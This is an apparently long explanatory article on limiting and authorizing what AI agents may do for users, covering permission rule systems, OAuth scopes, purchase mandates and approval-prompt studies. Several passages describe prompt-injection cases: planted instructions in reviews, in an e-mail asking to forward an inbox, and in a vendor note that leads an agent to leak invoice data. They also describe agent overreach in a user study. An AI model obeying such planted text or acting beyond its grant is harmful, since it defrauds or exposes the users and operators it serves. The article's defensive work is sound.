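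Operators have several reasons to object to agents. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) lists extra load, weaker fraud detection and the exposure of other people's data. Fraud is probably the most serious of these for a travel site. An assistant that logs in from a data centre and fills in forms in seconds may look much like a thief with a stolen password, and if the operator ignores those signs to accommodate assistants, thieves benefit too. The agent may also have followed instructions in a hotel review and booked a suite the customer didn't want, leaving the operator to handle the complaint and the empty room. Load matters less for a single booking, though operators have won cases over it. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a court stopped a crawler that generated about 1.5% of eBay's daily traffic.

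Amazon's spokesperson compared Muse to food delivery apps, saying such apps should respect a restaurant's decision about whether to take part. Amazon also says that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' credentials. Meta said at Muse's launch that the agent can use what people put in secure storage without seeing their passwords or payment details.

The delivery comparison is weaker than it looks because a delivery app brings a restaurant into its own business, while Muse's user already has an Amazon account and wants to use it. Zhang and Xu make the same distinction between an outside company seeking access for itself and a proxy whose authority comes entirely from the user. Operators also have mixed motives. Amazon complains that agents bypass its personalised shopping pages, and SiliconANGLE suggests that tens of billions of dollars in advertising may be at stake.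 Narrower rules, such as a cap on requests per minute or a fresh login before payment, are a better response to most of the genuine harms.

Zhang and Xu propose "certified delegation", a middle course between letting platforms exclude agents at will and giving users an unconditional right to delegate. A platform couldn't refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent met set requirements, including explicit authorization, revocability, an audit trail and respect for rate limits. It could still refuse every other agent. Zhang and Xu support the proposal with an economic model of a user, an agent provider and a platform. If the platform can exclude agents at will, the provider invests too little in making its agent work there, because it expects to be shut out or charged once it has spent the money. If users have an unconditional right to delegate, the provider invests too little in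 safety, because part of any damage falls on the platform and on third parties.

The paper's simulations use illustrative numbers, so they clarify the argument but don't show how much anyone would gain. The scheme also needs a certifier that both operators and hosts trust. The paper's most useful result may be that the strength of the user's and operator's claims depends on the environment. The user has a strong case for using an agent on a travel site, where most of the data is her own. In a private messaging service, the agent would read messages from people who never agreed to it, so the operator has a better claim to keep it out.

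### How an agent can identify itself

An operator can apply different rules to agents and people, or to good and bad agents, only if it can tell them apart. The simplest method is to check the user-agent string, a line of text in each web request that names the software making it. OpenAI uses `ChatGPT-User` for the agent that fetches live pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question. In November 2025, Modern Retail (2025) reported that Amazon had blocked that name in its robots.txt, the file that lists the automated visitors a site disallows. EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* notes that such rules aren't legally binding and that a bot can ignore them.

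The string doesn't prove which program sent it either, because any program can send any name. An agent that drives an ordinary browser will normally send that browser's usual string. Sites therefore look for other signs of automation, such as the reputation of an internet address or requests that come faster than a person could make them. Pattison and colleagues describe an arms race in which developers find a way around each new defence soon after it appears.

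Even large companies differ in whether their agents identify themselves. OpenAI's fetcher does, Perplexity chose not to label Comet's Assistant, and Muse browses without identifying itself, according to Amazon. This is largely because agents that identify themselves are the easiest to block. A duty to disclose is unlikely to work unless operators also accept some limit on their right to refuse, which is a good reason to adopt the two together.

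Hosts can offer better proof of identity. With the OAuth client ID described above, an impostor who copies the host's web address gains little, because the authorization server sends the one-time code only to a return address the host has listed. This protection is weaker for software on the user's computer, where another program may be able to listen at the same local address. For ordinary web pages, a host can sign its requests with a private key and publish the matching public key, so that the site can check who sent them. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard, defines how to do this.

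A signature would tell the travel site which company's assistant is calling, and the login would tell it whose account is in use.

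## Writing down what the agent may do

This user or the host has to write down her limits in a form that a gate can check, because neither a signature nor a login records them.

### The parts of a bounded action

A bounded action is an action together with the limits within which the agent may carry it out. A full description gives the action, its object, the limits on its arguments, the recipient, the amount, the number of uses, the expiry date and what the gate does with a call outside the bounds. In plain words, the user's permission might read:

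> The assistant may book one hotel room on the travel site for the nights of 12 and 13 March 2027. The total, with taxes and fees, may be at most $400, paid to the travel site with my saved card. This permission ends after one booking or at the end of 1 March. If only the price is too high, and the total is no more than $450, ask me. Refuse everything else.

The same permission as a structured rule, in an invented format:

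```
action:     book_room
object:     one room, any hotel
arguments:  check_in = 2027-03-12, check_out = 2027-03-14, card = "saved"
recipient:  travel site
amount:     total_usd <= 400
uses:       1
expires:    end of 2027-03-01
outside:    hold if only the amount fails and total_usd <= 450;
            otherwise refuse
```

Suppose the permission is still unused and the gate receives one of these calls:

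```
book_room(hotel="Harbour Inn", check_in="2027-03-12",
          check_out="2027-03-14", total_usd=385, card="saved")

book_room(hotel="Quay House", check_in="2027-03-12",
          check_out="2027-03-14", total_usd=430, card="saved")

cancel_booking(booking="TR-20418")
```

The gate allows the first call, which meets every limit. It holds the second for the user, because the call fails only the limit on the amount and $430 is below $450. It refuses the third, because the permission covers a different action. Once the first call has gone through, the gate also refuses an exact repeat, so a retry after a dropped connection can't book the user a second room.

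The number of uses and the expiry date are easy to leave out, because a rule without them still works correctly for the first booking. *CreepScope* (2026) distinguishes authorizing each call correctly from keeping an agent's access minimal for as long as a permission lasts. A gate that authorizes each call correctly can still leave the assistant able to book rooms in June.

Limiting arguments is only one way to apply least privilege. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) also applies it to which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs the tool, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority an agent passes to a sub-agent. It recommends judging any such mechanism not only by the attacks it stops but also by its false refusals, its delays and the work it gives the user. A tight rule can easily cause these problems. For example, if the travel site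 starts sending the tax as a separate argument, a gate that expects one total may refuse a valid booking.

### Rules about tools and their arguments

The simplest way to state limits is to list the agent's tools and mark each one as allowed, needing approval or denied. For example, the list might allow `search_rooms`, require approval for `book_room` and deny `cancel_booking`. Such a list is easy to understand, but it treats a $40 booking and a $4,000 booking alike. Some products have finer rules. Claude Code's, for example, can also match particular commands, file paths and web domains. But *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) found that the agent frameworks it audited control which tools an agent has but, by default, don't authorize each call.

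Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe a language for rules that do examine each call. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids calls to it, and sets conditions on the arguments, such as a maximum, a text pattern or membership of a list. Most of the hotel permission fits into two rules:

```
allow book_room when {
    check_in == "2027-03-12" and check_out == "2027-03-14"
    and card == "saved" and total_usd <= 400 }

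forbid book_room when {
    check_in == "2027-03-12" and check_out == "2027-03-14"
    and card == "saved"
    and not (total_usd <= 400) and total_usd <= 450 },
    fallback request user inspection
```

Progent checks forbid rules first and blocks any call that matches no rule. When a forbid rule matches, its fallback can stop the agent, return an error message so that the agent tries something else, or ask the user. The second rule asks the user before the $430 booking can go through. Progent's rule language has no counter or clock, so it can't express "one booking" or "until 1 March". Other software would have to withdraw the first rule once the assistant has booked the room.

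The right limits may also change while the agent works. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to do whatever an e-mail from Alice lists. At first the agent needs only to find that e-mail. In it, Alice asks for a summary of recent e-mails to be posted on Slack, so the agent also needs to read other mail and post to Slack. One of the e-mails it reads contains a planted instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. Alice's request, which legitimately requires more access, and the planted instruction both reach the agent as text returned by a tool.

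In Progent, a model can propose changes to the rules but needs approval to widen them. Let A(P) be the set of all tool calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if A(P′) ⊆ A(P), meaning that it allows nothing the old one didn't. An SMT solver, a program that determines whether a set of logical conditions can hold together, searches for a call that P′ allows and P forbids. The change takes effect automatically if there is no such call, and otherwise needs approval. Lowering the hotel ceiling to $350 is a narrowing, but it stops being one if the change also allows a third night, because the assistant could then make a booking that the old rules forbade. A planted instruction may fool the model into proposing wider access, but the solver's result doesn't depend on the model's judgement.

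Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a benchmark of banking, travel, messaging and office tasks in which tool results contain planted instructions. Attacks on an agent running GPT-4o succeeded in 39.9% of cases without a defence and 1.0% with Progent, and the agent completed about as many of its real tasks with Progent as without it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the attack success rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. In both tests, every change that gave the agent more permissions was approved automatically. When a person reviewed the first policy and each later change of this kind, no AgentDojo attack succeeded, and only 6% of proposed changes needed review.

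Most of the benefit came from the first policy, which a model wrote from the user's request before reading anything else. Without later changes, that policy cut successful attacks to 2.5%. This is encouraging for tasks like the hotel booking, where the request contains most of the limits. Limits on tool arguments also seem to matter, since a defence that only removed whole tools let more attacks through and completed fewer tasks.

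GPT-4o is an old model, though, and an attacker who knew the rules would look for harm that they permit. Shi and colleagues say Progent cannot stop such attacks, such as persuading an agent to prefer one valid product over another. A fake review that steers the assistant to a bad room for $399 would pass both rules above.

### Permissions on resources, for calls and for pages

Rules that check an action's arguments also need those arguments to show what the action does, and a click's screen position doesn't. Christodorescu and colleagues consider rules about clicks and keystrokes pointless. They describe ceLLMate, which applies its rules to the web requests that clicks produce and relies on the site's developers for information about what those requests mean.

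In *AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026), each permission pairs a resource that an agent reads or changes, such as the calendar for June 2026, with an action, such as read, write or create. Resources form a tree, so permission to read the calendar for 2026 includes June, but permission for June doesn't include July.

For a tool call, the application's developer supplies a function that determines which permissions the call needs based on its arguments. AC4A subtracts the permissions the user has granted and allows the call only if none are left. If an agent asks for events from January and February but has permission only for January, February is left and AC4A blocks the call.

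For a web page, a configuration file links parts of the page to resources and actions. Before the agent sees the page, AC4A hides every listed part that the agent has no permission to use. The same permission therefore applies to tools and web pages, so an assistant that isn't allowed to create a booking through a tool can't press "Confirm booking" either, if the button is listed. Unlisted parts stay visible and usable, whereas Progent blocks anything its rules don't mention.

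Sharma and Grossman demonstrate AC4A with a flight booking that involves Outlook Calendar, Expedia and a payment wallet. Their agent could read the calendar for June but not July, and it couldn't add an event. It could search for flights freely, but it needed the user's permission to book flight DL 1847 and then a separate permission to read the card. The demonstration shows that the mechanism works on real sites, but it doesn't measure how many attacks AC4A would stop or how many legitimate tasks it would block.

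AC4A has no simple way to express the hotel price limit. In one example, a developer would have to define a checkout below $200 as a separate resource from an ordinary checkout. Sharma and Grossman plan to add comparisons. Permissions also last until somebody removes them, so a user who lets an agent change one event on a certain day also lets it delete another event on that day later.

The greatest practical difficulty is maintaining the configuration files. Outsiders can write them, as the researchers did for Outlook Calendar without Microsoft's help, but a page redesign can break them. AC4A may then block legitimate work or expose something it should have covered, depending on the error.

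### Finding the smallest sufficient set of privileges

If the operator uses OAuth, it has already divided access into scopes, and the host has to decide which ones to request. This is difficult because several scopes may allow the same call. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) reports that this is true of 24 of the 37 methods (the operations a program can call) in Google Calendar.

In this invented example, the assistant needs to call one search method and one booking method. The scope `hotels:search` allows the search method and two others, and `bookings:write` allows the booking method and three others. A third scope, `trips:basic`, allows both methods and three others. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call gives the assistant access to seven methods, while `trips:basic` alone gives it access to five.

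MiniScope treats the choice as an integer program, a standard type of optimisation problem. For each scope s, let x_s be 1 if the host requests it and 0 if not. The solver minimises

Σ cost(s) · x_s

on the condition that, for every call in the agent's plan, at least one requested scope allows it. The cost of a scope is the number of methods it allows. If the plan later grows, the solver keeps the scopes the user has already granted and finds the cheapest addition. The user can allow the addition once, for the current session or permanently, or refuse it.

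The result is minimal only by that measure of cost. A scope that lets an agent delete a mailbox with one method scores lower than a scope that lets it read messages in ten different ways. Zhu and colleagues allow for other cost measures, and a builder who cares about damage should use one that reflects it. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) adds that Zhu and colleagues don't discuss whether the best solution is unique. Two sets of scopes may tie, with each allowing something the other doesn't, and somebody would still have to choose between them.

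The solver was better than language models at choosing the minimum scopes. Zhu and colleagues generated requests for ten real applications, including Gmail, Slack and Zoom, and gave the same task to five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The three commercial models found the minimum in 70% to 83% of cases, and the two open models in 20% to 34%. MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the agent's running time. The requests were synthetic, so the percentages may not hold in ordinary use.

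Zhu and colleagues found that six of the ChatGPT and Claude connectors they examined requested more access than their listed functions needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector had access to 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The extra access let it change and delete mail, although its interface listed only reading.

MiniScope doesn't limit what the agent does within a scope. With permission to send Slack messages, an agent can send any message to anyone in the workspace. The researchers chose such broad permissions because people who face a separate request for every recipient may start approving without reading. For the hotel, MiniScope could keep the assistant from cancelling trips if the operator has a separate scope for cancellations.

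### Labels that follow the data

None of these rules depends on why the model is making a call. A $385 booking on the right dates passes whether the assistant picked the hotel to suit the user or because it followed instructions in a planted review. Information-flow control addresses this by labelling data with its source and who may read it.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) introduces FIDES, an agent system that keeps two labels on everything the model takes in. The integrity label is either trusted or untrusted, and anything derived partly from untrusted data is untrusted. The confidentiality label can list the people who may read the data. If Ann, Ben and Cara may read one document and Ben, Cara and Dev another, only Ben and Cara may read a summary of both.

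*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out two rules that a gate can then apply, whatever the wording of an attack. The first lets an agent take a consequential action only if it decided to do so in a trusted context, with trusted values for the arguments that matter. The second lets it send data out if that decision meets the same conditions, or if every recipient is allowed to read the data.

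Guest reviews on the travel site are untrusted, so if the assistant reads one, its whole context becomes untrusted and the gate no longer lets it book without approval. FIDES can avoid this by storing the reviews in a variable that the planning model can pass along but not read. A second model, which has no tools, reads the reviews and returns an answer in a fixed form, such as a yes or no on whether guests found the rooms quiet. An instruction planted in a review could still cause a false "yes", but it couldn't cause a call to `cancel_booking`.

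With suitable policies, FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo. On average, it also completed 8% more tasks with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1 than a basic agent under the same strict checks. The guarantee assumes correct labels and trustworthy tools, and it covers only attacks. As Costa and colleagues acknowledge, a model can misread the user's intention even when all its data is trusted, and labels would not stop it from booking a $900 room by mistake.

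Such checks can also reduce the number of tasks an agent completes. Kolluri and colleagues cite losses of up to 30% on AgentDojo when an agent may not ask for help. Their own system, PRUDENTIA, gives the planning model the labels and rules so that it can plan around them. It can also ask the user to endorse a piece of data as trusted. If an e-mail contains ten jobs, one endorsement replaces ten approvals. On AgentDojo, PRUDENTIA completed up to 9% more tasks than FIDES without any human help and cut the number of interventions by a factor of up to 1.9. It needed no interventions on WASP, a benchmark of web tasks.

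These counts come from runs without attacks and assume that the user would have said yes each time. They also leave out a risk of endorsement. A user who endorses the e-mail vouches for all of it, including a line she didn't notice, and the agent may then act on that line without asking again.

### Purchase mandates

Most of these limits stay with the host, so the travel site and the card company still don't know about the $400 limit. They can learn of it from a purchase mandate, which is a record of what the agent may buy, signed with the user's cryptographic key. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, introduced two types of mandate. An intent mandate sets conditions, such as a price limit, for a purchase the agent makes while the user is away. A cart mandate fixes the exact items and price that the user approves while present.

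The recipient can check the signature and compare the charge with the mandate. This protects the user only if somebody who can stop the payment makes the comparison and tracks whether the agent has already used the mandate. The signature shows that the holder of the key agreed to the text and that nobody has changed it since. If the host holds the key, the signature shows only what the host's software agreed to. A mandate also doesn't protect the user from actions that cost no money, such as cancelling another trip.

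The forms differ most in what they attach a limit to:

| Form | Limit attaches to | $400 ceiling | One booking only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow/ask/deny list | A tool | No | No |
| Progent | A tool and its arguments | Yes, if the call states the total | No |
| AC4A | A resource and an action | Not in any simple way | No |
| MiniScope | An OAuth scope | No | Through "Allow once" |
| FIDES and PRUDENTIA | The origin and permitted readers of data | No | No |
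| Purchase mandate | A purchase | Yes | If the recipient tracks its use |

A builder will therefore usually combine several of them. For the hotel, narrow scopes could keep the assistant away from the user's other trips, an argument rule could set the price and dates, and labels could guard against planted reviews. The host would still need to count bookings itself.

### What 21 proposals leave unsolved

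A rule that expresses the right limit is of little use if the user can't write it. Michael and Roesner compared 21 proposals from 2024 to 2026 by how users specify their limits, how the software derives its internal rules from them, and how it enforces those rules.

Six of the proposals let users write the limits in ordinary language. Five ask users for nothing and predict the limits from the task or other context. Others offer fixed choices, security labels or structured rules, and one lets users write program code. The software may then apply the user's rule exactly, translate it by a fixed procedure, or have a model translate or guess it. To enforce the limits, some proposals rely on a model's judgement and others on ordinary code or the user's own decision.

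Twelve proposals keep the user's effort low, eleven give their specifications a formal basis, and twelve enforce their specifications deterministically, so that the same call under the same rules always gets the same decision. Of the twelve low-effort proposals, five also have deterministic enforcement and two have formal specifications, but none fully combines all three.

Michael and Roesner consider AC4A and PRUDENTIA the closest. AC4A lacks a concrete formal definition and relies on functions that application developers supply and that might themselves use a model. PRUDENTIA requires too much of the user. Progent may be closer than the survey suggests. The survey cites the August 2025 version of Progent and classes it as a system whose users write structured rules. In the current version, a model drafts the rules from the user's request, and a solver and ordinary code do the checking,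 so the draft is the weak point.

Only six of the 21 proposals clearly let users change or revoke a permission after granting it, and two of those allow it only between sessions. Under those two, a user who wants to lower her limit to $300 halfway through a long search would have to start again.

### From plain language to a rule

A model that translates "book me a room for at most $400" into a rule has to interpret $400 as either the total or the price per night. No solver can catch a wrong choice, because both rules are valid and the gate will enforce either one. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* raises the same concern about PAuth, a system that derives limits from task descriptions. A description may be ambiguous, and a manipulated prompt may cover more than the user intended.

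The translator should therefore work only from text the user wrote, as Progent's does for the first policy, and the user should see the result. AC4A turns a sentence such as "Grant access to calendar for July 2026 to see my schedule" into a permission that the user can edit before it takes effect, and it can turn active permissions back into plain sentences. A user can read a line such as "total for the stay: at most $400" in a few seconds. AC4A also has a YOLO mode, in which a model grants whatever permission the agent lacks. Sharma and Grossman describe this mode as insecure and suitable only for experiments or for cases where a log is enough.

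A model can instead decide which tools have which consequences, while the user sets a few lasting rules about those consequences, such as "never delete anything". Yan built this into the proxy described earlier. When the proxy discovers a tool, Anthropic's Sonnet 5 reads the tool's name, description and input schema and labels what it can do, such as spend, send or delete. If several of the user's rules apply to a call, the proxy applies the strictest one.

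To test the labels, Yan had three people independently label 120 tools. Yan refined the model's instructions on 20 of these and then froze them. On the other 100, the model's set of action labels matched the human set exactly for 69% of tools, and its main action matched for 90%. Yan deliberately included ambiguous and high-stakes tools, so results might be better on ordinary ones.

The model's labels matched exactly for 72.5% of all 120 tools. Simpler methods did worse, with 43.3% for matching keywords and 16.7% for sorting tools into broad read, write and admin scopes.

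Labeling errors matter more when a rule depends on the labels. In a simulation of "never" rules, the rules missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending tools with low-confidence labels to the user reduced the misses to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. Most of the wrong labels had high confidence, and only 3 of the 120 tools fell below the threshold for review.

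Yan also had the model label ten difficult tools ten times each, and five of them received different action labels on different runs. Ten clear tools got the same labels every time. None of these tests included a server that deliberately misdescribes its tools. Such a server would probably raise the error rate.

Yan concludes that the labelling isn't reliable enough to be a security boundary on its own. A host that connects to only a few servers can have a person check each label once, then recheck it whenever the tool's description changes. For the user study in the same paper, researchers checked the category of every action by hand.

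## Asking the user to approve an action

Even a well-written rule leaves some decisions to the user. In the hotel example, the gate holds a $430 booking at Quay House because it exceeds the limit on the amount but passes every other check. The user then has to decide whether to approve it, and her answer depends on who describes the booking to her and how well.

### Who shows the request

The agent host can show the request in the assistant's own app. The host's software has both the user's instructions and the tool call, so it can show the $430 total next to the user's limit of "at most $400". The main risk is that the host lets the model write the description. A model that has followed instructions in a planted review could describe a suite as a standard room or leave out a fee. Software can avoid this by copying the hotel, dates and total directly from the call. But the host gets the price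 only from the travel site's earlier responses, so it can't guarantee what the site will charge.

The travel site can also ask the user, through the MCP feature specified in Model Context Protocol's *Elicitation* (2026). When the assistant calls `book_room`, the server can reply with a message and a short form instead of booking the room. The client shows these to the user, then sends the call again with her answers. The client must show which server is asking, let her change her answers before they are sent, and let her decline. Since July, a server may send such a request only while it is handling a call from the client. Descope's *What the July 2026 MCP Revision Means for Identity* points out that this closes a route for phishing, because a server can no longer send the user unsolicited prompts.

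The server writes the message and the form, so it can misstate the price or hide a charge. Form fields can have default values, which clients are supposed to pre-fill. A travel site could include a pre-ticked box for breakfast at $24 a day, and a user who just pressed "Accept" would pay $478 for the two nights. The host's gate therefore has to check the answers as well as the original call. The site also takes a risk, because it receives only the word `accept` from the client and can't tell whether the user pressed a button or the host's software answered for her.

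An MCP extension called MCP Apps lets a server put its own interactive screens, such as a checkout page, inside the assistant. A user could easily mistake such a screen for one of the assistant's own. Descope, which sells identity software, recommends closely scrutinizing any such screen that commits a payment.

In WebMCP, the page controls even more of the approval step. In sample code from the Web Machine Learning Community Group, a shop's `buyProduct` tool calls a function named `requestUserInteraction`, which opens a dialog asking the user to confirm the purchase. The page's script writes the dialog, reads the answer and makes the purchase. A malicious page could therefore show one price and charge another, or skip the dialog.

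A dialog on the page also doesn't suit a hosted assistant, whose browser may run on a server where the user can't see it. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records a June discussion of this problem, including the case of a user directing a remote browser from a chat app on her phone. The group was considering a replacement, `requestUserInput()`, with three modes modelled on MCP's elicitation. It agreed to start with the mode in which the user responds on the page, and didn't decide on the two that could reach her elsewhere. In September, Chrome's guidance still described the draft as containing the old function, so a builder should check which one a browser supports.

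The same guidance, from Chrome for Developers (2026), recommends that sites set `consequentialHint` on tools that book travel or transfer money. The agent or the browser, neither of which is the seller, can then ask the user for confirmation. The site still decides whether to set the hint.

The third possibility is a separate channel that the agent can't read. In MCP's URL mode, the server sends a web address instead of a form. The client must show the user the full address, get her consent before opening it, and open it in a way that hides the page from the client and the model. MCP requires this mode for passwords and payment credentials. Here `accept` means only that the user agreed to open the page, so the server has to check separately whether she finished. It also has to check that the person on the page is the one whose agent made the call. Otherwise, an attacker could start a request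 and trick another customer into completing it.

The operator usually writes that page too, so the page can show the true charge but not the user's $400 limit. A hostile server can also link to a page that imitates a trusted one, which is why MCP recommends highlighting the domain. If the card's issuer asks the user to confirm the charge in the issuer's own app, the amount and payee come from the payment itself, but the issuer doesn't know the hotel or the dates. The host is best placed to ask about this booking because it has the user's limit, and the issuer's confirmation is a good second check on the charge.

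### A poor request and a good one

A poor request for the Quay House booking might read:

> Your assistant wants to use book_room on the travel site.
> [Allow] [Always allow] [Deny]

If an approval prompt for booking a room doesn't identify the room or state its price, the user can't tell what she is agreeing to. An "Always allow" option is worse, because one click would replace the carefully limited permission with an unlimited one. A friendlier prompt such as "I've found a lovely place for your trip, shall I book it?" also omits the room and price, and it adds the model's sales talk.

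A better request would be:

> Book Quay House for $430? This is $30 over your limit.
> You asked for: one room, nights of 12 and 13 March, "at most $400"
> This booking: one room, 12 to 14 March 2027, $430 with taxes and fees
> Payment: to the travel site, saved card ending 4471
> Cancellation: free until 5 March, according to the site's listing
> Cheaper rooms: none in the latest search [see results]
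> [Book for $430] [Not this one, keep looking] [Stay under $400]

The first line gives the reason for the interruption. The user's own words appear next to the arguments the site will receive, so she doesn't have to remember what she asked for. The host's software fills in the details from the call and from stored results. It attributes the cancellation terms to the site because it can't verify them. The two ways of refusing have different effects because a user who dislikes Quay House may still be willing to pay $430 for somewhere else.

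When an agent asks a user to approve a hotel booking, the cancellation terms may matter as much as the price, because a mistaken booking does little harm if she can cancel it for free the next day. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 about permission requests. They found that people weigh whether they can undo an action, and recommend that prompts show this, with stronger warnings where recovery is difficult.

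### When permitted steps add up to something forbidden

An approval prompt can show every detail of a call and still omit what makes the call wrong. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor "summary totals only". A vendor's note contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. It then asks to send the file to the auditor. The agent is allowed to send files, the auditor is an approved recipient, and the file name is unremarkable, so the prompt doesn't reveal that the file contains the data the user wanted to withhold.

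Hossain and colleagues call this a cumulative authorization failure. A reviewer can recognise it only by connecting the request to earlier steps, whereas a transfer to the wrong recipient is visible in the call itself. The flight and hotel that together broke a €1,500 travel budget are a similar case. Their remedy is an approval screen called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, which follows four design principles:

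1. Restate the user's intent, by quoting the original restriction word for word.
2. Bind the review to the exact action, by showing the tool, file and recipient as the software recorded them. If the arguments change after the review, the software has to check again.
3. Compose the consequence, by stating in one place what the pending action and the earlier steps will do together.
4. Keep every claim checkable, by linking it to the recorded events and showing gaps in the evidence as gaps.

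For the invoices, the screen shows the quoted restriction and the pending transfer. Just above the buttons, it shows a statement that "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows" and that sending it would pass it to the auditor. The screen doesn't label this a violation, so the reviewer still has to compare the statement with the restriction.

The statement comes from a monitor that records the agent's actual calls and ignores the agent's own account of them. The monitor also tracks where each file came from. Let L(z) be the set of sources behind a file z. If the agent writes a new file z′ after reading z₁ to zₖ, then

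L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

so the new file inherits the sources of everything that went into it. This is deliberately cautious, because the agent may have read a file without copying anything from it. Ancestry alone can't settle the invoice case, since an honest file of totals also descends from the raw rows. The monitor therefore considers how the agent derived the file as well. It then compares the combined effect with the user's policy and returns one of three verdicts: "unknown" if its record is incomplete, "violation" if the effect breaks the policy, and "allowed" otherwise.

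### Four approval screens compared

To test the design, Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. Each participant decided on 12 requests, six legitimate and six unsafe, for a total of 960 decisions. The tasks involved e-mail, calendars, cloud documents and purchasing, and had up to 12 steps.

The first interface was a conventional prompt with a short description. The second added the exact arguments of the call. The third added the user's original instructions and a full chronological log. The fourth was the Ledger, which contained the same facts as the log but connected them.

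| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| With exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| With instructions and full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The Ledger's added benefit over the log is less certain. After adjustment for the task and other factors, the Ledger reduced unsafe approvals by an estimated 7.9 percentage points, but the 95% credible interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so it includes no effect. The evidence that the Ledger saved time is somewhat stronger, with an interval from 0.1 to 11 seconds saved.

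The Ledger didn't help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps. Participants approved 7 of 30 such requests with each display, although with so few cases the study could have missed a modest benefit. Hossain and colleagues suspect that one sentence is too short to explain a chain of files, and suggest a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation.

A clear summary can also make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues cite an experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues in which a display helped people find errors in an agent's record faster but also raised their false confidence. In the Ledger study, participants' confidence matched their accuracy slightly better with the Ledger than with the log. However, every summary in the study was correct. Nobody has yet tested whether reviewers would notice a wrong one, which Hossain and colleagues call a necessary next experiment.

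### The monitor as a gate

The monitor can also block an action without asking anyone. In a separate test, it detected 107 of 120 violations (89.2%), missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It caught 95% of the violations that were visible in the call and 86% of the cumulative ones. It raised five false alarms on 120 legitimate actions.

Hossain and colleagues then ran two agents on small open models, with the monitor blocking both violations and unknowns. Unsafe actions fell from 43.3% to 5.0% of attacked runs for one agent, and from 48.3% to 5.8% for the other. Each agent completed 4 fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. These figures can't be compared directly with the volunteers' 24.2%, because the cases were different. But they suggest that a builder who has such a monitor should let it block clear violations and ask the user only about the unknowns.

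Without the user's own restriction, the monitor's detection of cumulative violations fell from 86% to 37.5% and its false alarms rose from about 4% to 12.5%. Generic warnings about sensitive actions are therefore a poor substitute for the user's words. The monitor also needs a complete record of events. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of it, detection fell to 63.8%, and blocking every unknown case lowered the share of legitimate runs the agent completed to 76.7%. An outside site may well provide only a partial record, since the host sees only what the travel site returns.

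### How often people stop a dangerous action

Half of the requests in the Ledger study were unsafe, so participants had a reason to read closely. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a test closer to ordinary work, where nearly every prompt is harmless. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work on a coding study and replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command partway through each session. Approving the prompt never ran anything dangerous.

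The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. Anthropic's automated review, in which a model decides whether each action may run, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The review blocked 800 commands that the testers had approved and allowed only 6 that they had stopped, so adding the testers as a second check after it would have raised the number blocked from 937 to 943.

People also blocked fewer of the dangerous commands over time, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

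Anthropic was testing its own product, and published the result to explain why automated review was becoming the default. The testers may also have been less vigilant because they worked in an environment built for the study, with no project or data of their own to lose. A developer might well look harder at a command that would wipe her own disk. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and this could have made some of them more careful. The 13.6% is at best a rough guide to what happens in a real office. The setting does not explain the decline over a session as easily, unless the testers who saw the most prompts were less careful from the start.

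Records of real use are consistent with this but are weaker evidence. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. Giri and Raina (2026), in *Introducing “Approve for me” in Kiro*, describe a one-week sample of command-line sessions with Kiro, Amazon's coding agent. In that sample, 15.8% of tool calls triggered a permission prompt, and users approved 97.1% of those prompts. Both companies published these numbers while promoting a feature that replaces prompts. Attentive users would also approve 97% of requests if 97% deserved approval, so only a test with planted dangers can show whether users are paying attention or approving out of habit.

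Constant prompts also lead people to switch them off. In Kiro's sample, 13.4% of sessions started with approvals turned off, as did 25% of interactive sessions in Claude Code. Other users write rules so broad that they have the same effect. Anthropic found that, as of June 2026, 5% of active users of the command-line version had allowed every shell command, and another 43% had allowed any command to an interpreter such as Python, which can do nearly anything. Adding a prompt for safety may therefore lead users to disable more important ones.

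In the Ledger study, people took about half a minute per decision with the most careful display. A user might accept that delay for one hotel booking but is unlikely to accept it for every search leading up to the booking.

### Why users' own rules didn't solve the problem

Standing rules are supposed to spare the user most of these decisions. Yan tested this with 113 Americans from outside the software industry, who supervised an assistant through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and errands. The day's tasks required 11 of the assistant's 18 actions. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

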